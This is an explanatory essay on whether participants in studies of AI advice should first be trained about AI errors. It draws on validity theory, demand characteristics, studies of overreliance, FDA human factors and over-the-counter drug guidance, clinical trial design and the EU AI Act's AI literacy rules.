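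Loyka and colleagues (2020) suggest judging the external validity of applied research by its populations, settings, outcomes and time frames. Training users changes the population, and it may also be part of the setting if the workplace provides it. Time frames are a particular weakness of trained samples, because a benefit measured ten minutes after a lesson may have faded six months later.

### Looking real and feeling real

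Wilson and colleagues consider mundane realism the least important kind of realism in a study. They care more about **psychological realism**, the extent to which an experiment triggers the same mental processes as everyday life. Their example is Cyberball, an online game of catch in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Few people have that experience outside a laboratory, and the other players are software. Participants who believe the other players are real people still find the exclusion intensely unpleasant, presumably for the same reasons they mind being left out anywhere else.

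A study can also describe a situation faithfully but fail to reproduce how people think and act in it. Wilson and colleagues report an experiment in which participants were told that five mice were about to receive a painful shock, and had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would send the shock to a single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of the people who faced this choice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only read a description said they would. Both of the invented chatbot studies have this problem, and skipping the lesson doesn't fix it, because someone pretending to have a sudden headache may not question an answer as hard as someone in pain.

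Berkowitz and Donnerstein make the related argument that whether laboratory results generalise depends on the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions, rather than on how much the setting looks like ordinary life. Untrained participants who use the real chatbot at home on their own phones are in a nearly perfect likeness of everyday use. But if they assume that the researchers have vetted the chatbot, they may accept advice they would otherwise question. By contrast, a trained nurse working through a simulated case might treat it much as she treats cases on the ward.

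Meaning is hard to observe, while anybody can check whether a screen looks the same, so an appeal to meaning could excuse almost any artificial study. Berkowitz and Donnerstein do limit such appeals by insisting that whether a laboratory result generalises is an empirical question.

Realism therefore favours untrained participants when the claim is about how people use the product now and those people are untrained. An evaluation of a consumer chatbot's current effects on first-time users meets both conditions. For a hospital with compulsory training, a trained sample is realistic, and a study that kept nurses from taking the course would be artificial. However, a researcher's own lesson is only a substitute for that course, and it may be shorter, better taught or fresher in participants' minds.

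A third kind of claim concerns future users, such as pupils in a school system that plans to teach AI literacy. A realistic test of how people use AI today doesn't help much with such claims. Participants trained for a study have more relevant knowledge, but they agreed to take the lesson, whereas whole classes of pupils would be required to.

### Experiments that aren't meant to resemble anything

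*In Defense of External Invalidity*, by the psychologist Douglas Mook (1983), rejects the assumption made so far that an experiment ought to resemble some situation outside it. Mook argued that many experimenters don't intend to generalise to the world. They may want to show what *can* happen, even if it rarely does, or to test a theory's predictions about what should happen in the laboratory.

One of his examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant rhesus monkeys, which Wilson and colleagues describe. Harlow separated the monkeys from their mothers and gave them two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in warm terry cloth. According to a leading theory of the time, the infants should have preferred whichever one supplied milk, but they clung to the cloth one regardless of which supplied it. The result counted against the theory even though Harlow hadn't sampled wild monkeys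 or imitated life in the wild.

Team B can use Mook's defence. The team's study shows that ordinary people *can* get the right advice from this chatbot, which is worth knowing even if hardly anyone currently does. Medical researchers similarly distinguish explanatory trials, run under favourable conditions, from pragmatic trials, run under ordinary ones. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982) support Mook's general position in *The Concept of External Validity*, arguing that progress in theoretical research is no reason to maximise external validity in any single study.

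Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, suggests that Mook may have conceded too much, because imitating everyday life can make an experiment worse. Chow's example is a freeway that is wet either because it rained or because somebody washed it. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the freeway, but they fit both explanations. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are much better evidence of rain, even though they look nothing like a road.

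The same reasoning can justify training participants. Suppose people accept a chatbot's mistakes either because they don't know it makes them or because checking takes too much effort. Both explanations predict that untrained people at home will accept mistakes, so observing more of them won't show which is right. A researcher could instead teach people about the mistakes without making checking easier. People should then accept fewer mistakes if ignorance was the cause, but about as many as before if effort was.

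Mook also observed that artificial conditions can strengthen a generalisation. If people who have just had a lesson on AI errors, have no distractions and are paid for correct answers still accept half of the AI's wrong advice, there is little reason to expect a tired parent at midnight to do better.

Mook's critics mostly accept his logic but dispute how widely it applies. Wilson and colleagues agree that testing a theory is often the goal, but add that a theory matters because it applies to everyday life, so researchers should never forget external validity completely. *Unjustified generalization* argues that an experiment that proves X can cause Y isn't designed to measure how much of Y in the world is due to X. It cites research on stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on tests when they worry about confirming a stereotype of their group. The effect appeared smaller in studies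 that more closely resembled high-stakes testing.

This is a serious limit for research on AI's effects, because much of it ends in advice to hospitals, schools or regulators. If Team B says that the chatbot *is* guiding people to the right care, it is making a claim about the world that Mook's defence doesn't cover.

### What a lesson gives away

Training also changes what participants think the study is about. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes how far people will go to be helpful once they have agreed to take part in research. When an experimenter asked some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically asked "Why?", while others who had agreed to be in an experiment asked "Where?" In another test, participants were given about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told to keep working. The experimenter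 gave up first, after five and a half hours. Orne acknowledged that these were informal trials with three or four people per group.

Orne's explanation was that participants want the study to succeed. They work out its purpose from whatever cues they can find and then, mostly without realizing it, behave in ways that support the hypothesis. He called the cues **demand characteristics**.

A lesson on AI errors is a very strong cue to what a study is measuring. Someone who has spent 20 minutes hearing that chatbots invent references, and is then given one to use, can guess that some of its answers will be wrong and that the researchers are counting how many she catches. She may check more carefully than she would at home even if the lesson taught her nothing new. A researcher testing whether people miss errors through ignorance or lack of effort therefore has to consider this third explanation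 for any improvement. Studies that measure the same people before and after a lesson add another cue, since, as Orne put it, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected."

The bias may also make training look less effective than it is. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey a study's purpose without being obvious. Participants who fully realize what the experimenter wants may "lean over backwards to be honest" and distort the result in the opposite direction. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount from the measured benefit of training.

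A placebo session on an unrelated topic controls for time and attention, but it doesn't give participants the same hint. One of Orne's experiments suggests a better comparison. Studies of sensory deprivation had reported striking effects from cutting people off from sights and sounds, and Orne wondered how much of this came from the alarming procedures. He had people sit for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich, deprived only of a watch and company. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button, while the other had no button and was told they were only controls. The groups differed in the direction he expected on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences were significant by a lenient standard.

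The equivalent for an AI study would be a session that tells people the researchers are interested in errors but teaches them no way to find any. If people in that session catch as many mistakes as the trained group, the lesson's content probably contributed little. An easier method, from Orne, is to show people the lesson and the task, stop them before they start, and ask how they think they would behave. If their guesses match what trained participants did, expectations could account for the result, though Orne regarded this as an approximation and not proof.

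Untrained participants respond to cues too. Someone who is handed a chatbot by a researcher would naturally infer that she is supposed to use it, and Orne thought that no experiment could be free of such hints. Some of this pressure also exists outside research. A hospital that runs a course on AI errors signals to its nurses that it expects them to check, and any extra checking that follows is a real effect of the course. But a researcher watches for only an hour or so, while the nurses have to keep checking on shifts when nobody is monitoring them.

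## How much should participants in human-AI experiments be told?

Orne worried that participants learn too much about what an experimenter wants. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, worry instead that participants in studies of AI advice know too little about the decision they face. Theirs is probably the best argument for instructing people first. If researchers want to blame a bad result on human bias rather than missing information, they must give participants everything a perfectly rational agent would need to find the best decision.

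### What a rational agent would need

A decision problem, as Hullman and colleagues define it, has an uncertain state of the world, a set of possible actions, a payoff for each combination of the two, and information that tells the participant something about the state. In their example, an AI predicts whether a flight will be late and a person decides whether to book it. The payoffs could be in dollars:

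| | Flight is on time | Flight is late |
|---|---|---|
| **Book** | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| **Don't book** | −0.50 | +0.80 |

If the chance of a delay is q, booking earns 0.5(1 − q) − q on average, and not booking earns −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q. Booking is better when q is below about 36%.

Now suppose the AI warns of a delay. It catches 80% of late flights but gives a false alarm for 20% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, 100 flights produce 40 correct warnings and 10 false alarms, so a warning means an 80% chance of delay and the person shouldn't book. If only one flight in ten is late, the same AI produces 8 correct warnings and 18 false alarms, so a warning means a 31% chance of delay and the person should book anyway.

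A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't tell which of these situations she is in. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study with this flaw, in which participants learn that the AI is 80% accurate and see its confidence in each prediction, but don't learn how often flights are late. People who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. That conclusion doesn't follow, because participants never had enough information to work out when they should follow the AI.

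When participants do have the information, researchers can start to investigate where a mistake came from. A person may misjudge how common delays are, misread the display, combine the two pieces of information incorrectly, or work out the right probability and then pick the wrong action. They may also have misunderstood the task. Researchers can never fully rule this out, so every test for a bias also tests whether people understood the instructions.

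Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, against this standard. Seven dealt only with perceptions or matters of taste. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as overreliance. Only 10 of those 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and three of the 10 did so in only some conditions. For another four, the papers were too vague to tell. Only seven of the 39 consistently judged answers by the same rule they had used to reward them. The sample predates ChatGPT, so the 26% may not describe current research.

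### What ordinary users don't know

Someone using a chatbot at home has very little of this information. The woman with the sudden headache doesn't know how often such headaches mean bleeding around the brain, or how often the chatbot gets them wrong. Consumer chatbots typically come with a warning that they can make mistakes, but no error rate. A single rate wouldn't help her much, since accuracy depends on the question and on how she asks it.

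A participant who knows the AI's error rate has been taught about the system's limits, unlike the deployed user. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers could convey the error rate by showing her solved examples, which would also give her something close to practice with feedback. Meeting their standard therefore largely means testing trained users.

The two designs can coexist because they answer different questions. Hullman and colleagues want to know whether people reason badly, while an as-deployed study measures whether people end up worse off. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that AI changed people's decisions even if nobody told participants the odds or the payoffs. But the researchers can't then conclude that people decided badly. Team A may say that its chatbot didn't help people choose the right care, but not that its participants were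 biased.

This also limits what "overreliance" can mean. Researchers usually count it whenever someone accepts wrong advice, but accepting advice that turns out to be wrong can be the best decision at the time, just as carrying an umbrella can be sensible on a day when it doesn't rain. The count is still useful to a health agency deciding whether to warn the public, because the agency needs to know how many people are following bad advice, whether or not they are being irrational. A designer looking for a remedy also needs to know whether people can use the AI's error rate, because publishing it won't help otherwise.

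Some researchers leave information out on purpose because people in real life also have to rely on intuition. Hullman rejects this reasoning in a blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024). Hullman argues that people have different goals and beliefs in an experiment than in real life, so what they do when they guess at the missing information may not be a good approximation of their ordinary behaviour.

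That reply is convincing about payoffs. A real patient knows what she stands to lose, whereas someone playing a patient for a few dollars may not know whether the researchers will penalise a needless trip to the emergency department. Telling participants this makes the study more like real life. The reply is less convincing about the AI's error rate, because real patients don't know that either. A sensible rule for an as-deployed study is to give participants the same information users would have in their own lives.

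Complete information can also make an experiment pointless. In another of Hullman and colleagues' examples, participants see election forecasts, decide whether to vote, and earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election. Their votes don't affect the simulation. If voting has a cost and the researchers explain all this clearly, anyone who understands will never vote, and the study will measure only how many people were confused.

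### Telling people to study the AI

Instructions also direct people's attention. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed early on how much this matters in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. At the time, researchers often tested an AI's explanations with a proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will say instead of making a decision with its help.

The team ran one online experiment of each kind, using the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted whether the AI would judge it to be above a certain percentage. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations alone, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Everyone who got explanations saw two types, one showing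 four similar meals and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Proxy task | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the AI with similar meals more** | 58% | 35% |
| **Preferred the AI with similar meals** | 62% | 37% |
| **Correct answers when the AI was wrong: similar meals** | 40% | 63% |
| **Correct answers when the AI was wrong: ingredient list** | 41% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the proxy task would have concluded that people prefer the similar meals and that the two types work equally well. People making real decisions preferred the ingredient list, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. The accuracy figures in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because people predicted the AI in one task and judged the meal in the other. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

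Their explanation is that the proxy task forces people to study the AI's reasons. In a real decision, people can skip the reasons and accept the answer, and they may have done this more often with the ingredient list because it took more thought.

In a third study, a much smaller instruction may have had the same effect. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the real decisions while thinking aloud, a standard method in usability research. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants think harder about them. Graduate students may also differ from the online workers in the main experiments.

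A later experiment with professionals suggests that realistic payoffs and odds matter too. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) brought back three fraud analysts from an earlier study. That study had found that explanations of an AI's fraud scores made the analysts more accurate, but half of its transactions were fraudulent. The new experiment used the actual rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague as they do at work, and measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

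The benefit of explanations disappeared. Analysts lost 8.9% of possible revenue with the AI's score alone, between 9.7% and 11.6% with the three real kinds of explanation, and 9.0% with randomly generated explanations. The score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% but reduced lost revenue only from 9.5% to 8.9%, because a mistake on an expensive order costs more than one on a cheap order. The experiment had three analysts and changed several things at once, so it can't show which change made the difference.

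### What a tidy case leaves out

Researchers also decide how much to tell participants about the case itself. *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of DoctOral-AI, a prototype that classifies photographs of mouth lesions as cancer, ordinary ulcers or injuries. Ten dental specialists, with experience ranging from under two years to over 15, diagnosed a series of photographs and had to commit to each diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The study aimed to compare a screen that showed all the AI's information at once with one that revealed it in steps.

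The stepwise screen was supposed to reduce overreliance, but the specialists' average weight of advice rose from 0.10 to 0.14. This measure is 0 when people ignore advice and 1 when they adopt it completely. With ten participants, the increase could easily be due to chance, and Turchi and colleagues say the study produced no strong performance results.

Turchi and colleagues learned more from the interviews. A senior clinician said, "We don't actually work this way," and would also want to know about a patient's braces, smoking and age. The photographs came without that information. Participants also saw them one after another, with the AI involved every time, but said that in practice they would use it mainly for difficult or ambiguous cases. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that an uninterrupted run of cases can itself make people complacent. If so, some of the overreliance seen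 in laboratories comes from the format of the experiments.

A study could meet Hullman and colleagues' standard and still have these omissions. A team could tell the specialists exactly how common each type of lesion was and how often the AI erred. The problem would then be well defined, but no dentist ever faces it in practice. Turchi and colleagues propose adding the patient's history to the cases, even though the AI can't use it. That would give participants more information without training them in AI.

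### Hidden training

Many experiments that never mention training still provide some. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether people decide better with advice from one, three or five AIs. Their 348 participants, recruited online in Japan, predicted things like whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before the 50 measured predictions, each participant completed a tutorial, a quiz and three practice cases with the answers revealed. Only people who got full marks on the quiz could continue.

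One quiz question was whether participants could change their prediction after seeing the AI's advice. This is reasonable to check, but it also draws everyone's attention to the option of changing their minds. The practice cases let people compare the AI's advice with the truth, which few products do. They can also give participants different first impressions of the AI by chance. The AIs here were right 70% of the time. If the practice cases are typical, about a third of participants (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) will see the AI get all three right, and they may start out trusting it more than those who saw it fail.

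During the measured predictions, participants also had to pick out the features the AI had mentioned in its reasons. Like Buçinca and colleagues' proxy task, this requirement stops people from skipping the explanation.

Even after all this preparation, participants deferred to the AIs. In the income task with three AIs, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs wrongly disagreed, compared with 60% when the AIs were split. Tsuchiya and Baba regard this as overreliance. It may also have been reasonable, since AIs are more likely to be right when they all agree than when they are split.

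Similar procedures are common in recent research. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* included a tutorial and comprehension checks, and participants in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) played two practice games before six measured ones. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which used a more cautious design, the researchers never told participants whether their financial decisions were correct, because professionals seldom find out quickly, if at all. But they checked beforehand that participants understood whether the AI would sometimes decline to give advice, which an ordinary user might have to discover.

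Researchers rarely run the same experiment without these steps, so it is hard to say how much they change results. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many people one such step affects. Participants had to answer two questions about each decision task before starting it, and got both right at the first attempt 90.7% of the time. In the other 9.3% of cases, the check held back someone who had misread the task or wasn't paying attention and who, outside the laboratory, could have carried on anyway.

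A researcher who wants to identify biases needs comprehension checks, since confusion would otherwise look like bias. In an as-deployed study, it makes sense to check that people understand the task but to leave questions about the AI until the end. Dropping everyone who fails is riskier, because people who misunderstand short instructions may also be the ones who misunderstand a chatbot.

Participants may also arrive with some training. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). Some crowd workers take part in studies all day, so they may be much more alert to planted mistakes than a typical first-time user.

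### Simulated AI and false accuracy claims

Some experiments use simulated AI, as Buçinca and colleagues did in their experiment with meals. Their AI always made its mistakes at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23. Researchers couldn't control a real system's mistakes this precisely, but simulating the AI usually means deceiving participants, who believe that the advice comes from a working AI.

Experimental economists effectively ban lying to participants. Collins (2026) explains why in *The AI behind the curtain* and notes that research on human-computer interaction has no such norm. People who suspect a trick behave differently. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants who thought the researchers were deceiving them were less likely to go along with the group. Deception can also spoil later studies, because crowd workers who repeatedly learn afterwards that the AI was fake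 may stop believing researchers.

Lying about an AI's accuracy causes a more specific problem. Collins discusses a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that supported this claim. Its accuracy on the test cases was 66.5%, and because the researchers had reversed some of its predictions, the advice participants saw in the main task was right only 58.3% of the time.

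Suppose a participant would be right 65% of the time alone, and researchers tell her that an AI is 85% accurate when it is actually less accurate than she is. Following its advice would be sensible given what she was told, but would make her less accurate than she was alone. Her loss would come from believing the researchers, so it isn't good evidence of bias. Rastogi and colleagues defended the gap between stated and actual accuracy as realistic, since an AI's accuracy can fall on new kinds of cases. That is a fair reason to study how outdated or exaggerated beliefs about a product affect users, but it doesn't show that users reason badly from those beliefs.

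Collins thinks researchers have less of a technical excuse for using fake AI now that language models can give real advice on almost any task, although researchers who use them give up some control. One compromise is to save a real model's answers in advance and choose a set with a known share of mistakes. The advice is then genuine, but the researchers still decide how often it is wrong, and participants can't ask follow-up questions.

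### First use and later use

Usability researchers faced a version of this choice decades before chatbots. In *A Survey of Software Learnability*, Grossman, Fitzmaurice and Attar (2009) distinguish initial learnability (how well people perform when they first use a system) from extended learnability (how their performance changes over time). Of the 88 papers they examined that used the word "learnability", 45 didn't define it, 17 meant first-time performance, 8 meant change over time, and only 4 meant first-time performance after instructions, which is roughly what Team B measured.

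The usual argument for testing first use without instruction is that people don't study software before they use it. According to MIT's *Lecture 3 Learnability*, they start with something they want to do and explore the interface to see if they can do it, so any learning is secondary. This describes Team A's participants well only on their first day.

First impressions of a product can mislead. In a small test by the usability firm MeasuringU, people completed a task faster with one product on the first attempt, but faster with its rival on the next two. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the test only illustrates how a ranking could change. Similarly, an AI tool that is awkward at first may become more useful than its rival after a month, and even a realistic study of first-time users would miss this.

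A lesson doesn't reliably bring users to that later stage. Grossman and colleagues separate users' experience with an interface from their knowledge of the subject and their experience with similar software, and 20 minutes of teaching may change only the first. The direct way to measure extended learnability is to let untrained people use the product for several weeks and test them repeatedly. They will probably get better at writing requests, because they can see when an answer misses the point, but they may not get better at spotting false answers.

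## How do medical regulators decide whether to train test participants?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects participants in a medical device safety test to get roughly the training that real users will get. Device makers therefore have less choice than academic researchers, who can decide whether to train their participants.

The FDA sets out this rule in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), its main guidance on testing whether people can use a device safely. It revised the guidance in August 2026, mostly to update definitions. According to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL, the expectations for final testing haven't fundamentally changed. Guidance isn't law, so a company may use another method if it meets the legal requirements.

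### Matching the training to real use

Before the final test, the manufacturer lists the device's critical tasks, those where a mistake could seriously harm someone. Entering the dose on an insulin pump would be one. People who resemble the intended users then do all of these tasks with the finished device under realistic conditions, while observers look for errors.

If most or all real users will get little or no training, the FDA says that test participants shouldn't get any either. Otherwise, the content, format and delivery of their training should be as close as practicable to what users will get. In the FDA's view, a test that follows different training "is not valid". So a company shouldn't have an engineer coach participants if buyers will get only a leaflet, or withhold a course that every nurse has to take before using the device.

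The FDA treats other kinds of help in the same way. Participants should have the manual if real users would, but nobody should tell them to read it. They may phone a help line if real users will have one, but the person answering shouldn't be in the room or guide them through the test. Participants also shouldn't think aloud, because people don't do that in ordinary use. This seems a reasonable precaution, since thinking aloud may have changed which explanations people preferred in Buçinca and colleagues' small study of meal photographs.

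Manufacturers have more freedom earlier in development. They can ask people to think aloud, or try out different lessons to find out how much teaching users need. The FDA warns that participants at this stage may be "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful", so the results don't show how the finished product will perform. A chatbot company could also use both designs. It could run studies like Team B's while it develops a lesson, then test the final product with whatever training its users will get.

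### Promising more training

When people make dangerous errors in the final test and the manufacturer proposes more training or rewritten instructions as the fix, it needs to show the FDA data that the change reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

Under this rule, a company couldn't answer Team A's result just by saying that users should learn to list their symptoms. It could cite Team B's result as evidence that a lesson can work, but it would also have to give real users that lesson. Otherwise, Team B's participants would have had training that real users don't get.

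Even with good data, training is one of the FDA's least preferred remedies. The agency prefers to design the hazard out, for example with a connector that doesn't fit the wrong tube. Its second choice is safeguards such as alarms, and its last is warnings and training, which depend on people remembering what they learned. A chatbot that asked how quickly a headache came on would help everybody who types "bad headache", including people who would never take a course.

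### What 15 people can show

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Lay people and health professionals count as separate groups, as do children and adults. For a device used by both patients and nurses, that means at least 30 people.

A test with 15 participants is usually enough to reveal a common error but can easily miss a rare one. If a share *e* of users would make a particular error, the chance that at least one of the 15 participants makes it is 1 − (1 − *e*)¹⁵. That chance is 79% for an error that one user in 10 would make, 54% for one in 20, and 14% for one in 100.

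The test also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether a device benefits anyone. A chatbot could pass because everyone operated it correctly and still leave people no better at choosing care than they would be without it. Team A's trial, unlike the FDA's test, measures the chatbot's effect on people's choices.

The training patients receive in practice often varies. A nurse may show one patient how to use an injection pen, while another patient gets only the box and leaflet. Manufacturers therefore commonly test both a trained group and an untrained group. This fits the FDA's advice to separate users whose knowledge or experience could change how they use the device, and to include at least 15 people in each group.

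Averaging the two groups would be a mistake. If six of 15 untrained people make a dangerous dosing error and none of the 15 trained people do, the combined error rate is 20%, which describes neither group. The trained group's success doesn't make the pen safe for patients who get only the leaflet. The comparison also gives only a rough estimate of how much training helps, even if training was assigned at random, because a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 64 percentage points.

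### Letting the lesson fade

People forget some of what they learn, so a test right after a lesson can make training look more effective than it will be in practice. The FDA calls this loss **training decay** and wants some time to pass before the test. An hour's break, such as lunch, is sometimes enough, but other cases call for a day or more, particularly if forgetting could make the device dangerous. For some home devices, participants may take the instructions home and read them if they like.

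Team B would break this rule if it tested people as soon as the lesson ended. In the invented scores used earlier, AI access raised scores by 2 points for untrained people and 7 for trained people. If only half of the extra 5 points remained after a delay, the benefit for trained people would fall to 2 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.5 points. If only 20% of users ever took the lesson, the average benefit across all users would then be 2 + 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5 points, only 0.5 more than if nobody had taken it.

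A one-hour delay is a very weak test of memory. A nurse who takes a course in January may not see a dangerous AI error until June. Ideally, the time between training and testing in a study would match the time between the real course and the moment people need what it taught. Researchers who want to measure how memory fades over several months should test different people at each delay, since every test gives participants more practice.

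Some skills improve after a lesson because people keep using them. The FDA therefore matches the number of attempts participants get to real use. Someone using a public defibrillator in an emergency can't practice first, so participants should use it only once. If people use a device often and learn it gradually, participants can try it several times, and observers should collect data each time.

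### What the 2026 guidance adds

In May 2026, the FDA finalised separate guidance on which results companies should include when they ask to market a device. Officials explained it at a town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). The guidance makes training part of what the FDA reviews, but doesn't change how companies should run tests.

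Companies changing an existing device must consider whether the change affects its interface, users, uses, environment, labelling or training. If not, a short summary is enough. If so, the company must consider whether the change also affects a critical task, in which case it may need to submit new test results. Lenz (2026) notes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that an important late addition lets companies argue that a device's simplicity, safe history or existing safeguards make new results unnecessary, even when critical tasks are involved. Lenz still advises companies to be ready to share their results with the FDA.

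One of the FDA's examples is software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the company improves only the detection algorithm, it needs to submit just a summary, with no new user tests. That makes sense if the danger is that someone will press the wrong button, but less sense if the danger is overreliance. Suppose the old version missed 100 of every 1,000 lesions and doctors caught half of those themselves. If the new version misses only 20, doctors may stop looking and catch none. Patients would still be better off, with 20 missed lesions instead of 50, but a user test of the old version wouldn't reveal that doctors had stopped catching the software's mistakes.

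The exemption also depends on the training staying the same. If the course taught doctors which lesions the old version tended to miss, it might need rewriting, and then the company could no longer say that only the algorithm had changed.

### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

The FDA's user tests are meant to find errors, while clinical trials measure benefit. Clinical researchers have also debated realism in their trials since 1967, when the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch distinguished explanatory trials from pragmatic ones. An **explanatory trial** is designed to isolate a treatment's effect, while a **pragmatic trial** is designed to help people choose between the options they actually have.

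In their example, cancer patients take a drug for 30 days to make the radiotherapy that follows more effective. The comparison group gets radiotherapy alone, either after the same 30-day wait or immediately. If they wait, the groups differ only in the drug, so the trial is explanatory, but no doctor would delay radiotherapy for no reason. If they start immediately, the trial is pragmatic. It compares two realistic plans, but the result combines any benefit of the drug with the harm of delay.

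The same choice comes up when an AI tool comes with a lesson. An explanatory trial would give the comparison group the lesson too. A pragmatic trial for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool and the lesson together would let that group carry on as usual. A pragmatic trial can therefore include training if the hospital would adopt the training along with the tool.

Schwartz and Lellouch also argued that pragmatic trials need different statistics. If two options cost the same and work equally well, it doesn't matter which one a hospital picks, so the only mistake worth avoiding is picking the worse one. On the same assumptions as before, an as-deployed trial with 350 people and a true benefit of 2 points has only about a 24% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit, but the AI group will score higher about 89% of the time. That could be good enough for choosing between two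 equally expensive chatbots, but not for claiming that a chatbot works or for deciding whether to use one at all when it costs money and may cause harm.

Few trials are entirely explanatory or entirely pragmatic. Researchers can use PRECIS-2, which Kirsty Loudon and colleagues published in 2015, to rate nine features of a trial from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). The features include who can take part, how researchers recruit them, where the trial happens and which outcome it measures. Extra training mainly affects the rating for organisation, which covers the expertise and resources needed to deliver the treatment. Making everyone use the chatbot affects a separate rating for how strictly the trial enforces adherence.

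Team A would score 5 for organisation because it added no training. If it excluded anyone who had trouble with English and required everyone to consult the chatbot, it would score much lower on eligibility and adherence. Team B could also score 5 for organisation if it ran its trial in a hospital where the lesson was already standard. PRECIS-2 ratings measure how well a trial fits its intended setting, so researchers have to name that setting before they rate the trial.

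### Drugs that people buy without a doctor

Non-prescription drugs are probably a closer comparison to consumer chatbots than insulin pumps are. Nobody trains the buyer, who has to decide from the packaging whether the drug is suitable and how to take it. Companies that want to sell a prescription drug over the counter may therefore have to show the FDA that people can do this without a doctor.

They can use three kinds of study. In a **label-comprehension study**, people read the proposed label and answer questions about invented cases, such as whether someone with liver disease should take the drug. The sample should include people who read poorly. In a **self-selection study**, people decide whether the drug is right for them, given their own health. In an **actual-use study**, they take the product home and use it for days or months with little more than the label to guide them.

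A person can pass the first test and fail the others. One person may understand that people with liver disease shouldn't take a drug but not realise that her own diagnosis counts. Another may correctly decide that the drug is suitable for her but take too many tablets. Warnings about AI can fail at the same three points. A user may not understand that chatbots make mistakes, may understand this but not see that a mistake would matter for her own question, or may see that and still not check the answer. Asking people whether they understood the warning tests only the first point.

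Actual-use studies are realistic, but researchers can't watch what happens at home. In 2023, the FDA approved Opill, the first daily contraceptive pill available without a prescription in the US. In Opill's actual-use study, nearly 30% of participants reported taking more pills than they had received, which made their diaries hard to trust. A study of chatbot use at home has a similar weakness, because the company's logs record what people typed but not whether they then went to the emergency department.

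When a label isn't enough, the company can sometimes change how people buy the drug. An FDA rule finalised in December 2024 allows non-prescription sales with an extra condition, such as a questionnaire in an app that screens buyers for health risks. A study of such a drug should include the questionnaire because no ordinary buyer could skip it. For the same reason, a test of a chatbot as deployed would include any compulsory tutorial.

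### What the EU requires

The FDA asks manufacturers to give test participants the same training that users will get. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring some organisations to support or provide training, though its general training duty became weaker in 2026.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers, which develop AI systems or put their name on them, and to deployers, which use them professionally. Both used to have to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". It adds that they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. EU lawmakers justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller companies.

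The duty still covers ordinary chatbots at work, and it includes contractors as well as employees. But *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the law prescribes no standard course or certificate. Self-study could be enough at one company, while another might run a course with several stages. Reporting that participants "had AI literacy training under the AI Act" therefore tells readers very little about what they know. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part, and a study should report the same details.

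Stricter rules apply to people who oversee high-risk AI, such as some systems used in hiring or healthcare. Under Article 14, providers must enable these people to understand the system's capabilities and limits, and to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (July 2026 text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

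The 2026 amendment delayed both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. For those products, the European Union can limit the Article 14 requirements where existing product law gives at least equal protection.

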